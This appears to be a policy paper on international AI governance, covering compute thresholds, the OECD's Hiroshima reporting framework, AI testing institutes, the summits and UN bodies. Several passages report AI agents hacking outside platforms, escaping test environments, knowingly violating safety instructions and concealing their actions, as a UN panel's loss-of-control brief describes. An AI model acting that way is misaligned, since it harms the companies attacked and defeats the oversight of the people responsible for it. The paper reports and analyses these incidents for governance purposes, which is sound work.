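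The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, came into force in 1995. It names Codex as the source of international standards on food safety. WTO members must base their food safety measures on those standards unless they can justify stricter protection, and a measure that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. Codex had not changed its voluntary procedure, but a government that departed from a Codex standard now risked losing a trade dispute.

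This immediately affected Codex's politics. In July 1995, its members approved limits for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, because they could see that the United States would use the result against the European ban on hormone-treated meat. The United States and Canada later challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a measure can be "based on" a standard without conforming to it, so Codex standards were still not binding law. The European Union lost anyway because it had not supported the ban with a proper risk assessment. In 1999, the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate against trade worth $116.8 million a year, but the European Union kept the ban.

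In 2012 Codex again split almost evenly, voting 69 to 67 to approve limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner. Once a standard has consequences, members care more about it and find it harder to agree. The same could happen at AI standards bodies, where engineers currently do much of the work.

Whether this counts as drift depends on which institution one considers. It resembles drift at Codex, where the rules stayed the same while their effect changed. But no one had blocked or neglected an update, and the effect changed because governments had deliberately negotiated a treaty. At the WTO, the treaty created a new rule that relied on another body's standards.

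### Could trade law do the same for AI?

An AI standard could gain some of this weight without a new trade agreement. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already requires members to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Unlike the SPS Agreement, it does not name the bodies that may write these standards. In 2002, the Appellate Body applied the technical barriers agreement to a European rule on which fish could be sold as sardines. It held that a Codex standard counted as an international standard even without proof that Codex had adopted it by consensus.

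The organization that writes the standard does have to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body rejected a standard from a group that countries could join only by invitation. The international standards organizations ISO and IEC, which have a joint committee on AI, would probably pass that test, but the OECD and the network of AI institutes probably would not. The best-known AI standard from ISO and IEC, number 42001, covers how an organization manages its use of AI and sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

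The comparison with food has more serious weaknesses. Food is traded as goods, which the agreement on technical barriers covers. Most people use frontier models over the internet. Trade law is more likely to treat this as a service, and the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a much weaker role. Governments could also invoke national security, and would do so more readily over frontier AI than over beef. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall the result by appealing.

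Trade law may also do little for safety, because it limits governments that regulate without requiring any government to do so. A country that never tested its AI models would break no trade rule, while one that tested them more strictly than the international standard required might have to defend its tests. A weak standard could therefore become a ceiling on testing. A strong one would protect cautious governments from challenge, but countries would first have to agree on it. Codex can draw on decades of toxicology to set a residue limit, but no equivalent body of evidence shows how much dangerous capability is too much.

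### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

Many proposals for AI oversight use computing power as a trigger because it is easier to measure than danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act is a regional law enforced by a regulator, but an international forum could easily adopt the same threshold.

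A number like this drifts as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the start will take 10^25 / *r*^*t* operations after *t* years.

| Years since the threshold was set | Needed if it falls 3 times a year | Needed if it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^25 | 10^25 |
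| **1** | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, a developer could match the original capability with a ninth of the computing power at the slower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the faster one. Either amount would be far below the threshold. To keep catching that capability, regulators would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years at the slower rate, or about every fifteen months at the faster one.

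The slower rate is close to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The rate of 6 is slightly above that range, but it is a reasonable fast case because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which has the same lead author, gave higher estimates than earlier work.

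Both rates could mislead a regulator. The 2024 figure measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone build a weapon. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the improvement appears only at large scale and that small models have gained far less. If so, the table exaggerates how quickly models below the threshold gain dangerous capabilities. On the other hand, developers can improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and the Act's threshold counts only training compute.

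The same fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because developers keep spending more on training. GPT-4 was probably the first model above 10^25 operations when it came out in 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch had counted more than thirty. At the same time, the rule misses smaller models that are as capable as those it was written for. Companies can cite the growing number of covered models to ask for a higher threshold, while safety advocates can cite the missed ones to ask for a lower one, and the threshold stays the same unless someone settles the argument.

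The AI Act provides for some of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within three months (they can extend this to six). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users, and the Commission's scientific panel can alert it to such models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not present the risks the Act is meant to address.

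The EU's arrangement is much better than Wassenaar's, where one member can block an update. Opponents in the EU need a majority in one of two institutions to do so. But the Commission still has to decide that an update is necessary, and it can delay that decision if companies or governments press it to.

An international forum could go further and lower its threshold on a fixed schedule, but it would have to guess the rate in advance. If it assumed a factor of 3 a year and the true factor was 6, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. Because the field moves much faster than most governments, it would probably be safer to let a technical committee revise the number every year and to require a majority to overturn a revision rather than to approve it.

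### Whether drift can create a function

In each of these cases, the function already existed. States had agreed to protect refugees, control exports or write food standards, and changing circumstances then affected how many people, goods or governments the rules covered. None of these changes gave the bodies power to inspect or to demand information.

Codex is the hardest case to fit into that pattern because outside enforcement has extended the reach of its standards without Codex doing anything. WTO members created one of the five oversight functions, attaching consequences to failure, when they signed the SPS Agreement, and they and the WTO's panels exercise it. Codex still cannot penalize anyone, even though it seems to have gained that function.

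An AI forum with only general principles could not benefit in the same way, however important AI becomes, because the principles would be too vague for a trade panel or a national regulator to apply. To reach Codex's position, a forum would have to write specific, testable standards while they are still voluntary and governments have less reason to fight over them.

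## What the OECD, the AI institutes and the summits have added so far

The best-known international standard on AI is still a set of general principles, the OECD's AI Principles, which more than 40 governments adopted in 2019. G7 ministers had first proposed governing AI internationally in 2016, at a meeting in Takamatsu, Japan. The Principles call for AI to be transparent, secure and accountable, among other things. They gave the OECD's staff a mandate on AI that no parliament had to ratify, and the G20 based its own principles on them. Since then, the OECD and other groups of broadly like-minded states have added a good deal to them, mostly by layering.

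### Why the Global Partnership on AI struggled

Canada and France wanted an expert panel for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The United States stayed out at first. According to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, the United States joined in 2020 partly to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. When the country joined, the body also changed its name, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members and the OECD as its host.

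Centres in Montreal and Paris organized all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. Money was also short, because the founders had attracted members by letting them expect that contributions would be small, in kind or voluntary, and because governments found it almost impossible to pay for a centre that belonged to another government. Staff changed often. Brookings estimates that a new body of this sort needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

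The members also disagreed about the Partnership's purpose. Many of the experts who joined thought they would advise on policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted the Partnership to produce practical tools. These countries insisted that policy was for government officials, meeting in places like the OECD. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts produced a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking incidents.

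In July 2024, the OECD announced that it would merge the Partnership with its own AI work, making a layer that had grown up beside that work part of it. The combined body kept the Partnership's name and covered 44 countries. Unlike the WHO's programme on human reproduction, the Partnership had never had committed donors. The merger solved this problem because the combined body could draw on regular dues as well as voluntary contributions. But it had no power over developers, since neither of the merged bodies had any.

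### How the G7 borrowed the OECD's staff

The OECD came closest to oversight at the G7's request. In May 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency, and by December its ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. In March 2024, the ministers promised to develop, with the OECD's help, a way to monitor its use. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* calls it a "monitoring mechanism" and acknowledges that leading AI developers informed its design.

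The G7 has no secretariat of its own, so it added a function by using the OECD's. Because the framework is voluntary, OECD members that might have resisted an obligation had little reason to object, but developers also have no duty to take part.

The first version had 39 questions, mostly open-ended, under seven themes, and set no length or format. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people in the field. They credit the flexible format with attracting very different organizations, and found that companies benefited internally from having to document their practices. But the reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and only one focused more on specific models. Some organizations wrote as developers,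 others as users of someone else's model.

It was also unclear who the reports were for. Companies interviewed about the first round had OECD officials, policymakers and other audiences in mind. Bogen and colleagues mention that interviewees in a University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. The objection matters because the Financial Action Task Force became influential largely by publishing judgements that people could compare.

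### What changed in the second version

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, under France's G7 presidency. It designed this version to be simpler, especially for small and medium-sized firms, with different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (OECD, 2026).

| | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 39, mostly open, under seven themes | The same seven themes; several questions combine tick boxes with free text |
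| **Reports** | 25 during 2025 | 31 between June and September 2026 |
| **Main countries** | Japan 9, United States 7, France 0 (first 24 reports) | France 9, Japan 7, United States 6 (first 31 reports) |
| **AI agents** | No specific questions | Specific questions about risks and controls |
| **Checks on the answers** | None on substance | None on substance |

The rise in French reports suggests that the country chairing the G7 has a lot of influence over who takes part. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first round. Few of the reporting organizations work on frontier AI. The OECD's public list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, but as of 19 November 2026 the list had no report from Meta or xAI.

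More than 50 organizations pledged in May to complete the new questionnaire, but only about twenty of them had a report on the list by mid-November. The French developer Mistral had pledged but not yet reported. Amazon had not filed a new report either. Its only one dated from October 2025, although participants are expected to report every year.

The tick boxes make the answers easier to count, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* presents as one of the main improvements. The first detailed results concern AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 described how they deal with agents throughout their risk management. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including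 the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

That last number is useful because an agent's access often determines how much harm it can do. But the figures measure how many organizations claim to do something, and a small consultancy counts as much as OpenAI. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the companies with the most capable agents have those agents under control.

### Powers the OECD has not used

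The OECD checks very little of what organizations report. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. Organizations are also told, in the notice that accompanies the published reports, to leave out confidential information, so the framework can collect only what they are willing to publish.

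The pilot rules did, however, allow the OECD to ask an organization for non-public supporting information, and to remove it from the list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. If the staff regularly asked for evidence and delisted companies that could not provide it, the reporting exercise would become a mild form of verification. This would be conversion, since the rules would not have to change.

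However, the notice now published with the reports grants neither power, and it states that the OECD does not review or verify what organizations submit. A company that disliked the questions could stop reporting. If it were delisted, it would lose only its place on a web page, unless customers or governments started to treat the listing as a condition for doing business.

The framework missed incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. While organizations were filing their reports, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked outside platforms including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed unauthorized intrusions into three companies. *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*, in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, describes both disclosures. The information came from the companies' own announcements, not from the OECD. The OECD also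 runs an incident monitor, which gathers cases from news coverage. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest article on the OECD's site, links to an entry in the monitor on agents escaping their test environments. Such a record helps researchers find patterns, but it cannot warn governments about incidents the press has not yet reported.

### What the network of institutes does

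Several governments have created institutes that run their own tests on AI models. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates the network's work.

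The network's joint tests have mainly been exercises in how to test models. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. In the second, in early 2025, members used more than 6,000 translated prompts to compare two models' safeguards in ten languages, and found that their strength varied by language. Anyone can download these three models, so the testers did not need the developers' permission.

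A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan as the exercise's leaders, and leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on both downloadable and closed models. They wanted to find problems with the tests more than to compare the models, so the exercise could improve evaluators' methods without holding any developer to its claims.

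This work led to the network's first common guidance in July 2026, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written for independent evaluators. Some of its most valuable advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A poorly chosen prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless, so evaluators may need to adapt the prompts to each model to find its full capability. They should still grade every model's answers in the same way. If a second AI model does the grading, they should check a sample of its grades against human judgements.

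The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically, most of which measure capability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. The network can thus help two evaluators reach comparable scores, but it offers no common view on what score would make a model too dangerous to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to focus on agents next.

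Such guidance is more specific than the OECD's Principles, and therefore closer to a standard that a regulator could adopt. It also shows how one member's work can become the network's common position, because it builds on a draft guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. In February 2026, NIST promised that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

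### Access depends on the developers

The network has no right to see unreleased models, but some of its members can see them because developers have agreed to it. In May 2026, the American institute reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards in the finished product would mask.

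These are the strongest examples so far of a public body obtaining non-public information and checking a developer's claims. But the agreements are between one government and individual companies. They provide for testing in classified settings and feedback from officials across the US government, and rely on companies to improve their products voluntarily. They do not guarantee that other governments, such as Japan's or Kenya's, will learn the results.

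American testing has since become more ambitious and more secretive. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House announced a voluntary framework in August 2026 without releasing the document, the metrics or a start date. Herald Business described a plan for companies to hand over new models up to 30 days before release. It used the word "required", which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, and reported that the thresholds were classified. Other governments cannot adopt thresholds they are not allowed to see, so the country with the most access to frontier models is developing standards it may be unable to share.

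Control of the institute is moving too. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would transfer to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A network that depends on such institutes can lose expertise or access when one government reorganizes.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

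The institutes grew out of a series of summits. The first, the AI Safety Summit, took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the same time. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks, and to hold back a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set themselves. National leaders there also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the network.

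The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, gave much more attention to investment and adoption. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its main statement. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked for the UN's AI advisory body, calls the turn since Bletchley "whiplash" and notes that many attendees found the Paris meeting closer to a trade show. The most recent summit was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Beforehand, the AISI announced that network members would meet there to compare what they had learned about testing, and the OECD planned to contribute to a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI.

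The British and American institutes also changed their names. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. A few months later, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This name seems to follow from an executive order to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reported that NASA was also hurrying to comply with the order.

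### Was the turn away from safety conversion or drift?

The evidence points to conversion rather than drift, because drift results from neglect and these changes were decisions that identifiable bodies made on known dates. Each summit's host chose its title and agenda. The network confirmed its new name at a meeting in San Diego, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* cites evolving priorities and the pace of the technology as the reasons. The members kept the network's membership and its lack of binding rules, but redirected it towards measurement and public trust in AI.

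The term "conversion" still fits here, although governments rewrote names and mission statements and conversion is supposed to leave the formal rules alone. Mahoney and Thelen apply it to the YMCA, whose leaders also redirected an organization without replacing it. The summits also meet their conditions for conversion, because hosts have almost complete discretion over the agenda and no participant can veto it. A future host could therefore turn the series back towards safety at a single meeting.

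Some of what the early summits produced drifted. The promises companies made in Seoul still stand, but no later summit gave anyone the job of checking whether the companies had kept them, even as models became far more capable. Because each company sets its own limits, its promise to respect them needs more outside scrutiny as the risks grow, and the governments that had welcomed the promises did not provide it.

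The practical work also changed less than the new names suggest. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the network's new name as a move from safety frameworks to the science of evaluation, but the network's joint tests had been about evaluation from the start. The American institute still works on dangerous capabilities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the institute developed with the company Scale AI to test whether models give dangerous help. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

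Events then pushed Washington back towards testing. *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, links the May agreements to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding critical software vulnerabilities. Washington was again concerned about dangerous models, but as a matter of national security. The main loss from the conversion was therefore the prospect of governments managing these risks together.

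### How the forums score on the five functions

The table below rates each forum on what it can do now. It lists the network separately from its members' institutes because the institutes, not the network, have access to unreleased models.

| | OECD | Network of institutes | Institutes acting alone | Summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obtaining non-public information** | None in practice; reports are public | None of its own | Partial; developers grant access | None |
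| **Setting standards** | Partial; broad principles and a reporting format | Partial; methods for automated tests | Partial; testing guides, some secret thresholds | Weak; voluntary company promises |
| **Checking claims independently** | None; staff check only that reports are complete | Weak; joint tests mainly improve methods | Partial; tests before and after release | None |
| **Attaching consequences to failure** | Very weak; possible delisting | None | None; companies choose whether to act | None |
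| **Responding to incidents** | Weak; a public record | No common system | No shared duty to alert others | None |

Standard-setting is the only function that the OECD, the AI institutes and the summits have all at least begun to perform. It is also the easiest to add by layering. The functions that would constrain a developer are still missing or depend on the developer's consent.

Some assessors might give the OECD no credit for consequences, since it has not announced any delisting for a false report. Others might give it some credit for information, because writing a report can lead a company to disclose a practice it had never described in public. Neither change would alter the overall pattern much.

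### Is a distributed network good enough?

Scattered functions are not necessarily a problem. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), another Brookings publication, argues that it would be premature to consolidate AI governance in one body. The technology changes too quickly and has too many uses for a single organization to follow. Rivalry between the United States and China also limits what a universal forum can agree, so the deepest cooperation will be among like-minded countries. A network of many forums can route work to whichever is fastest and survive the failure of any one of them. Duplication also lets governments run natural experiments to see which efforts succeed.

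Their model is internet governance, in which a loose group of organizations sets technical standards with limited government involvement. They acknowledge that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security later.

The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, a July 2026 article from another American think tank, is more critical of the results. It argues that governments have become very good at producing principles, but that nobody is clearly responsible for putting them into practice. Institutions develop their own methods, which makes it hard to compare findings or learn from failures. The article warns that AI governance could become a set of "disconnected initiatives". It proposes a federation of institutes rather than a central authority, with common standards for reporting incidents, shared testing methods and stronger regional networks, particularly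 outside the rich countries where most AI governance takes place.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the structure than about whether the existing connections are strong enough. The first round of Hiroshima reports supports the Atlantic Council. Twenty-four organizations described their practices so differently that readers could not easily tell whose worked better, which limits the reports' value as an experiment. The second version and the network's testing guidance support Kerry and colleagues, since in both cases existing bodies noticed a problem and started to fix it without a central authority.

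The comparison with the internet has a bigger flaw. Computer networks follow common protocols because a machine that ignores them cannot connect, but a developer can ignore the OECD's questionnaire and still train and sell its models. Having many forums does not help either, because it protects only the functions that at least one of them performs.

Chesterman adds that institutional design cannot be separated from power. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, while states control markets, infrastructure and important inputs, and neither group has much incentive to use its power for a common purpose. He also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred others were party to none. Kerry and colleagues could reply that a small group can move first and admit others later, as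 the Global Partnership did when it grew from 15 members to 29, but the Partnership had very little power to share with its new members.

Distributed governance can still be effective if one body has power over the companies and applies another's standards. In aviation, the US regulator uses ICAO's rules to decide which flights to restrict. The network's guidance could play a similar role in Europe. It already refers evaluators to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers that sign it to show that their safety evaluations are valid and reproducible. If European officials accepted the network's methods as the normal way to show this, the guidance would start to affect developers that had never agreed to follow it.

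## What the United Nations has added, and what it could convert

Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, and its Security Council can give orders that all members must obey. Neither the OECD nor the network of AI institutes has comparable membership or powers. But UN members have so far set up only two bodies on AI, one to study it and one to discuss it, and the Security Council has held briefings on AI but has not issued any orders.

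### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They publish a summary report each year and can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts at most two days.

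The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

Both bodies have tight limits. Neither covers military AI. The panel's report must be "non-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The panel also has no right to demand documents from a developer or to test a model. The Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs.

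The Assembly also gave the panel and the Dialogue no new money. The Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources", which are shrinking. The United Nations budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, after cuts of about 15 percent in funds and nearly 19 percent in staff. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). Donors may make voluntary contributions as long as these are public, but disclosure would not stop a donor from choosing what to fund.

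Both bodies are layers, and they looked harmless enough for the UN General Assembly to adopt the resolution without a vote. But the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members, for terms starting in February 2026, and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate as calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the objection could not stop the appointments.

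### What the two bodies have produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A co-chair counted more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives lower figures of 3,000 and 163. On either count, the turnout was far wider than at any AI summit. Secretary-General António Guterres's announcements there included a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The panel released a preliminary report with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

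The panel came closer to oversight in September with its first thematic brief, which examined the incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a summary of the brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that humans could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, can act on that goal and operates in surroundings that do not stop it. He says all three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict that humans would lose control in earnest.

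Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel on why more capable systems may not be safer. Better training can fix failures caused by a lack of knowledge, but if a system is pursuing the wrong goal, better planning only helps it pursue that goal more effectively.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the panel's account presents a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability, and that the panel itself is opaque. The first complaint is only partly fair, because the brief also lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel's mandate may explain some of the emphasis on technical causes, since experts who are not allowed to prescribe policy will find it easier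 to discuss training methods than liability.

The brief is also a small example of conversion. The Assembly had asked for syntheses of existing research, but the panel can choose its own subjects, and it reviewed one company's accident about two months after the company disclosed it, without needing any government's approval. If the panel did the same after every serious incident, it would start to resemble an accident investigation board, though it would depend on what companies and outside evaluators choose to publish. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres encouraged frontier labs and safety institutes to engage with the panel, which is as much as he could do.

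The ban on military subjects may meanwhile drift. Guterres warned in Geneva that the models and chips that civilians use are now also on the battlefield. If he is right, a panel confined to civilian AI will be able to examine less and less of what matters, unless it interprets "military" narrowly.

### How the Security Council began to legislate

The strongest power the UN could convert belongs to the Security Council. Under the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council impose measures once it finds a threat to the peace. For decades it used Chapter VII mainly to deal with particular countries or crises, as when it imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait.

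That changed on 28 September 2001, when the Council adopted resolution 1373. It declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace and ordered every state to make terrorist financing a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution named no country and set no end date. Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified in the nearly two years before the attacks of 11 September. The Council's vote bound every state to those duties without waiting for ratification.

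In April 2004, after a Pakistani-led network was found to have sold nuclear technology abroad, the Council used the method again. Resolution 1540 requires all states to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the materials involved and control their export. Both cases are clear examples of conversion, because the Council put its emergency powers to a new use while the Charter stayed the same.

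Each resolution came with a committee of all 15 Council members to review compliance. Within 90 days, states had to send the 1373 committee a report on the laws they had passed, and within about two years every UN member had sent at least one. The committee replied with questions and asked for further reports. In 2004 the Council gave the committee a staff of experts, who also visit countries that agree to receive them. The 1540 committee also works from national reports, and its experts enter each country's laws into a standard matrix that shows the gaps.

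Neither committee can fine anyone or inspect a company, and the Council has not imposed sanctions on a state merely for failing to pass the required laws. The Financial Action Task Force reinforced Resolution 1373, because it was already pressing governments to pass much the same laws and could list those that did not. No equally powerful body did the same for Resolution 1540, and many states still have gaps in the controls it requires.

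The Security Council did not define "terrorism" in resolution 1373, and some governments cited their duty to fight it when passing laws that they then used against dissidents. An order to suppress "dangerous AI" would carry a similar risk.

### The complaint that the Council was making law

States normally become subject to new international rules by agreeing to them. In 2004, critics of Resolution 1540, with India among the most outspoken, argued that the Charter gives the Council police powers for emergencies but no general power to legislate. Fifteen governments had written permanent rules for more than 170 others without a treaty conference or ratification. Five of the fifteen could also veto any rule that didn't suit them. The resolution concerns non-state actors, so it placed no limits on the nuclear arsenals of those five.

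The Council's defenders reply that the Charter lets it decide what threatens the peace, and no court routinely reviews its decisions. In 2004 its members consulted more widely than in 2001 and held an open debate. China got the Council to remove a reference to intercepting shipments. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour, although it had shared many of the critics' doubts. Almost every state has since reported under both resolutions.

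The defence has largely prevailed as a legal argument, but it is weaker on legitimacy, since governments may file reports because they fear the consequences of refusing. The Council has used this power sparingly. It did so again in 2014, when it required states to criminalize travel abroad for terrorism, but it has never legislated on a technology in general.

### What five vetoes mean for AI

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 2001 and 2004, all five feared the people the rules were aimed at, and none had to restrain an industry it valued. Frontier AI is different because the leading developers are American and Chinese, and both governments see them as a source of national power.

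On 23 September 2026, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Earlier meetings, in 2023 and 2024, had covered AI more broadly. France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's remit (de Mooij, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). A European diplomat told The Straits Times that the central question was whether interacting algorithms might one day start a war (*AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*).

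The United States answered that it would not accept a global regulator. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling other governments to legislate for their own people, as Americans would for theirs. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador attacked major powers that guard their technological edge and said that tech giants should submit to regulation by law. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own domestic controls, Britain called for company transparency and better protection against incidents, and France called for common rules under the UN.

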